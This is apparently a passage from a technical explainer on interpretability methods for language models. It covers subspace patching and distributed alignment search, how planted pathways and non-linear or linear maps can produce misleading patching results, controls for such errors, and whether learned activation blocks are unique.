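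They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a success through a hidden pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

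Liu and Chen's method restricts each feed-forward neuron in later layers to the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. In the first example, this restriction would reset b to 0 and undo the patch.

The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. These high scores are partly due to the test's design, because resetting a planted neuron is almost the same as switching its pathway off. When the pathway was spread over 128 neurons that all stayed within their normal ranges, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in several cases but still failed on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.48.

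When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the more visible kinds of planted pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. So patching the residual stream does not by itself prevent the error. But Liu and Chen had made the pathways strong, so the result doesn't show how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes on "is" and "are" at the last token depended on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These checks would miss unusual combinations of normal values, so the true rates could be higher.

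Some current tools, such as the software library *reward-lens* (2026), use simpler checks. The library flags a patched activation if its distance from the average natural activation, scaled by the usual variation in each direction, exceeds 2. It then labels a flagged patch harmful if the patch has a large effect, but a genuine patch should have a large effect too. The threshold is also very low for a long vector, since a typical draw from a 768-dimensional normal distribution has a scaled distance of about 28.

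*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares interventions on Gemma 3 at two neighbouring tokens. The interventions moved the activations similarly far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though a hidden pathway at one of the tokens remains possible.

### Controls for subspace interventions

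The following controls catch different errors, and several of them would miss the one in the first example.

- Split the patched direction into its null-space and row-space parts, rescale each to length 1, and patch them separately. If the row-space part does much less than the whole direction, the effect may depend on variation that later weights ignore. Patching the whole activation is a quick additional check. In the residual stream, the split has to be made relative to particular heads, and the choice of heads can be wrong.

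- Patch random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, and adjust them to change the activation by the same amount. This catches effects that any disturbance of that size would have. It is a weak test of a trained subspace, because training can select an unusual direction from among thousands. A harder comparison trains a second subspace in a place where the variable should not be.

- Measure outputs that should stay the same. A patch that changes a city's country but also changes unrelated answers may be copying too much from the donor or damaging the model. Trying several contexts can also reveal side effects like the one in Grant and colleagues' network.

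- Test on inputs that played no part in training. Makelov and colleagues found that a direction trained on only two names worked much better on those names than on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, recommends whole families of held-out prompts along with control patches of unrelated states. This control catches overfitting, but the misleading direction in layer 8 passed it.

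- Measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones, and check the activity of later neurons as well. A large distance is a warning that the model may be in an abnormal state. A small distance is weak reassurance, given Liu and Chen's results.

- Check whether later layers compensate for the intervention. Makelov and colleagues note that normally inactive backup components can take over when a researcher disables part of a model, which can make an important block look unimportant. To detect this, hold the suspected backup heads at their original outputs and repeat the intervention. If it lowers the preference for the correct answer by 3 with those heads held fixed but by only 1 when they can respond, they have hidden two-thirds of the effect.

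## Whether the blocks are unique

More than one division of the residual stream can pass every test described so far. Some differ only in the choice of axes inside each block, which is harmless. Others draw the block boundaries in different places, so a claim like "this block holds the year" depends on which division the researcher happened to find. The number of alternatives depends largely on which changes of coordinates the search allows.

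### Any network, any algorithm

DAS normally searches over rotations, but its definition of success allows any invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates. A patch then applies φ to the base and the donor, copies the chosen coordinates across, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to the stream. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any such map, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

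- One could list all the possible inputs in order. This is true of texts, because each is a finite string of tokens.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet this condition, if the arithmetic is exact.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
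- The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a layer has two coordinates and there are four inputs, numbered 1 to 4. Let φ send the activation for input n to (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the input by itself, so the first can serve as the block for any variable.

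Patching from input 3 into input 1 gives (3,1). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation φ⁻¹ sends it to. The pair identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. We can do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs.

The full proof repeats this step one layer at a time. There are always enough unused activations, because a network is continuous and an activation that produces some output is surrounded by a region of activations that produce the same output.

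In effect, φ contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to output them. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that φ exists, but not that training can find it or that it will work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks for φ. They first tested a small feed-forward network on the equality task from the section on DAS, where the network must decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. When φ was a rotation, accuracy for the two equalities dropped substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even when the feed-forward network's weights were random.

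Another experiment compared two algorithms for "(A and B) or (B and C)". One computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately, while the other computes "A or C" and combines it with B. With rotations, the second algorithm fitted better in the later layers. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in nearly every layer, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

The researchers then studied the indirect-object task in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first or second name. They trained each map on a million patches at the middle layer, swapping half of the dimensions.

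Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. A model that can't do the task can still get a perfect score, because the measure counts only patched runs and the map φ can supply the answers. The two smallest models failed the task even after full training. Non-linear maps aligned them too, but with lower accuracy than in their untrained versions.

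The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the first. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that rotations detect something the model learned. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues, who share the intuition, say they can't justify it formally.

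In these tests, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could not find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. A lookup table would fail in the same way, since it has no entries for new names. The untrained control in the price-tag experiment also failed on new inputs. For the trained 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation was fairly accurate.

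Repeating a search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control, especially if the test includes new names or values as well as new sentences. But a trained network has more structure than a random one, and a search can use that structure to produce misleading results that this control would not detect.

### The dilemma and a reply

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model stores non-linearly. If they allow every map, they learn nothing from a perfect score. There is no principled rule for choosing a level of complexity in between. Researchers had the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself.

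Some networks store information non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. If a symbol appears twice, both copies lie on one line, so the two positions can't have separate subspaces. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

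A block in a direct sum is a linear subspace by definition, so the theorem does not make every division of the stream trivial. But it shows that much of a successful patch's value as evidence comes from the restriction on the map.

Geiger, who also helped develop DAS, and his co-authors reply to the theorem. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar arguments about physical systems in 1988 and 1992. Even a contrived map gives real control over the network's output, but a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

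Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes has the same relation as a pair of faces. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows. A lookup table of shapes and faces gives no basis for predicting how the child would do with arrows. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price-tag question with an amount in Turkish lira.

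They add that the contrived maps were very hard to learn in practice. This was true of one hypothesis about the equality task, that a block holds the first object itself, which stayed near 50% with every map, but not of the indirect-object task.

### Linear maps can also invent a variable

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can link two directions that are unrelated in the model, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. Its example is a false grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

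Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The model continues with "are" if the second coordinate is positive and "is" if it is negative. All the subjects are singular, so "the man" gives (−1,−1) and "the woman" gives (1,−1). Take the line through (1,1) as one block and the vertical axis as the other:

the man: (−1,−1) = (−1,−1) + (0,0)

the woman: (1,−1) = (1,1) + (0,−2)

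Patching the first block from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1,1), and the model continues with "are". The reverse patch gives (−1,−3), and the model continues with "is". Both results agree with the false rule, although this model never uses gender to choose a verb. A check for unnatural activations might not help, because "the women" would also produce (1,1).

Perpendicular blocks prevent the error in this example. A perpendicular patch along (1,1) moves "the man" only to (0,0), on the boundary between the two outputs, and no other direction in the plane moves it across. If the genders were further apart, a perpendicular patch would succeed too. Sutter and colleagues prove one theorem for invertible linear maps and another, with stricter conditions, for rotations.

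They then looked for such cases in real models, using a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two coordinates. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, patches that followed the false gender rule had a strong effect on new test prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for a variable that records whether the units digits carry a one in two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so patching the variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. They found this variable with the slightly more flexible maps, after rotations alone had failed.

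Further tests suggest that Llama doesn't use this plane for carrying. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. By contrast, for genuine subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the region that produced their own outputs. Removing the plane lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though other parts of the model may have compensated. The same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which ordinary addition never requires.

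Testing on new inputs did not expose these linear maps, although it can expose a lookup table. More useful evidence came from plotting where ordinary activations lie and from removing the block as well as patching it. The results also favour perpendicular blocks as a cautious default, although a search limited to them would miss any genuine blocks that are not perpendicular.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

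In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with a correct set of blocks and ask how much the coordinates can change before the blocks lose their roles. They consider accounts in which each block determines one concept, and setting a whole block to a fixed value sets its concept.

By their theorem, the changes that preserve every account of this kind consist of any invertible change inside each block, followed by a permutation that only exchanges coordinates with the same possible values. The permutation may separate a block's coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of where they went.

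Zaghw and colleagues illustrate a harmful change with two binary coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each forming its own block. The change uses XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match:

y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, y₂ = x₂

| Original (x₁, x₂) | New (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | (0,1) |

The four states remain distinct, so no information is lost. But setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying the current value of y₂ into y₁ rather than writing a fixed value. Recovering x₁ requires both new coordinates, and recovering x₂ requires y₂, so the two concepts can't have separate blocks. Setting y₁ to 0 would make x₁ equal to x₂.

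To prove that no other changes of coordinates are safe, Zaghw and colleagues consider the most detailed account, in which each concept is the entire content of its block. If a change preserves this account, each original block can be recovered from its own group of new coordinates, so the change doesn't mix the blocks.

A less detailed account may remain correct even if the blocks are mixed in some ways. In one example, the blocks are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, and the concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃ mixes the blocks but leaves both concepts unchanged, because the two copies of x₃ cancel. For instance, (1,0,1,0) becomes (0,1,1,0), and both concepts still equal 1. Patches that test only these two concepts would therefore succeed with either division. To distinguish the divisions, researchers would have to test other information in the blocks.

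The theorem also shows how much a set of blocks would reduce the stream's freedom to rotate. A rotation of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream has 294,528 degrees of freedom. With twelve blocks of 64 dimensions, rotations inside the blocks account for 24,192 of them, or about 8%, and evidence from the model has to determine the remaining 92% or so.

The theorem doesn't provide that evidence, because it takes the blocks and the causal account as given. It doesn't show whether a language model has such blocks, how to find them, or whether two searches will find the same ones. It also assumes that the causal account is exact and that researchers always edit whole blocks.

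### When statistics can recover the blocks

Some methods recover blocks from data alone. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) looks for a linear change of coordinates that makes the blocks statistically independent. Under its assumptions, it recovers the blocks up to their order and an invertible change of coordinates within each block. Zaghw and colleagues point out that their theorem covers both ambiguities, so neither would change a block's causal role.

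Suppose two independent coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random, so the data lie at the corners of a square. Turning the axes by 45° puts the points at about (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). If one new coordinate is non-zero, the other must be zero, so the new coordinates are not independent. Apart from changes of order and sign, the original axes are the only perpendicular ones that give independent coordinates.

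The same method fails if both coordinates follow bell curves of equal width. The data then form a round cloud, and the coordinates along any two perpendicular axes are independent. ISA therefore requires that no independent part of the data follow a bell curve.

The blocks also have to be as small as possible. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all independent, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} are independent blocks, but so are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}. NDM, which has nearly the same aim as ISA, started from 32-dimensional blocks in GPT-2. If several small, unrelated variables share a block of that size, other groupings may be just as independent.

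Language-model activations may break other assumptions of ISA too:

- Properties of text are often related. For instance, a document's topic affects its vocabulary.
- ISA assumes an invertible mixture, so it can't recover each feature separately if there are more features than dimensions.
- A sum of many small contributions tends towards a bell curve, which leaves little statistical structure for finding the right axes.
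- ISA uses the same blocks for every input, whereas the directions a model uses may depend on context.

Independence also doesn't guarantee that the blocks match the model's computation, as Huang and Hahn's experiment on Qwen suggests.

### Agreement between separate searches

If blocks reflect something general about how models learn, separate searches should find matching ones. Zaghw and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with small autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. Each artificial data point was the sum of two parts, and each autoencoder had two blocks with separate decoders whose outputs were added.

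The researchers trained a reference autoencoder and ten others from different random starting points, and kept the four of those ten whose reconstruction error was below 1%. They matched the blocks using codes for the same data, then transferred edits of a concept from the reference to the other four. The edited outputs differed from the correct ones by 0.9% to 1.2%, compared with 0.7% for edits in the reference itself. The blocks therefore agreed well enough to transfer an intervention. But the design of the autoencoders already matched the structure of the data, and the test excluded the six that did not meet the error threshold.

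Evidence from language models is less direct. Sutter and colleagues repeated their search on five training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and found a perfect non-linear alignment in most cases. One model never learned the task, and the search failed on another that had. The search tests only whether each model has some alignment, so it doesn't show whether the blocks match across runs. McCann's finding that a rotation can map feature directions between small transformers is more encouraging, but it doesn't cover complete divisions of the space. On artificial data, separate copies of Jerpelea and Ananthram's block-sparse featurizer often split features differently.

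These experiments do not compare complete divisions of separately trained language models. A researcher could run NDM on two training runs of one architecture, fit a rotation between their streams using general text, and measure the overlap between the best-matching blocks. This overlap would have to exceed the best match among many pairs of random blocks. The choice of axes inside each block would not affect the result, because overlap depends only on the subspaces.

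The same measure could compare different methods or layers within one model without fitting a rotation. To compare models, the researcher would have to fit the rotation without using the blocks, because a rotation trained to match the blocks could create the agreement being tested. A stronger test would patch matching blocks from one model into the other and check whether they change the same part of the output.
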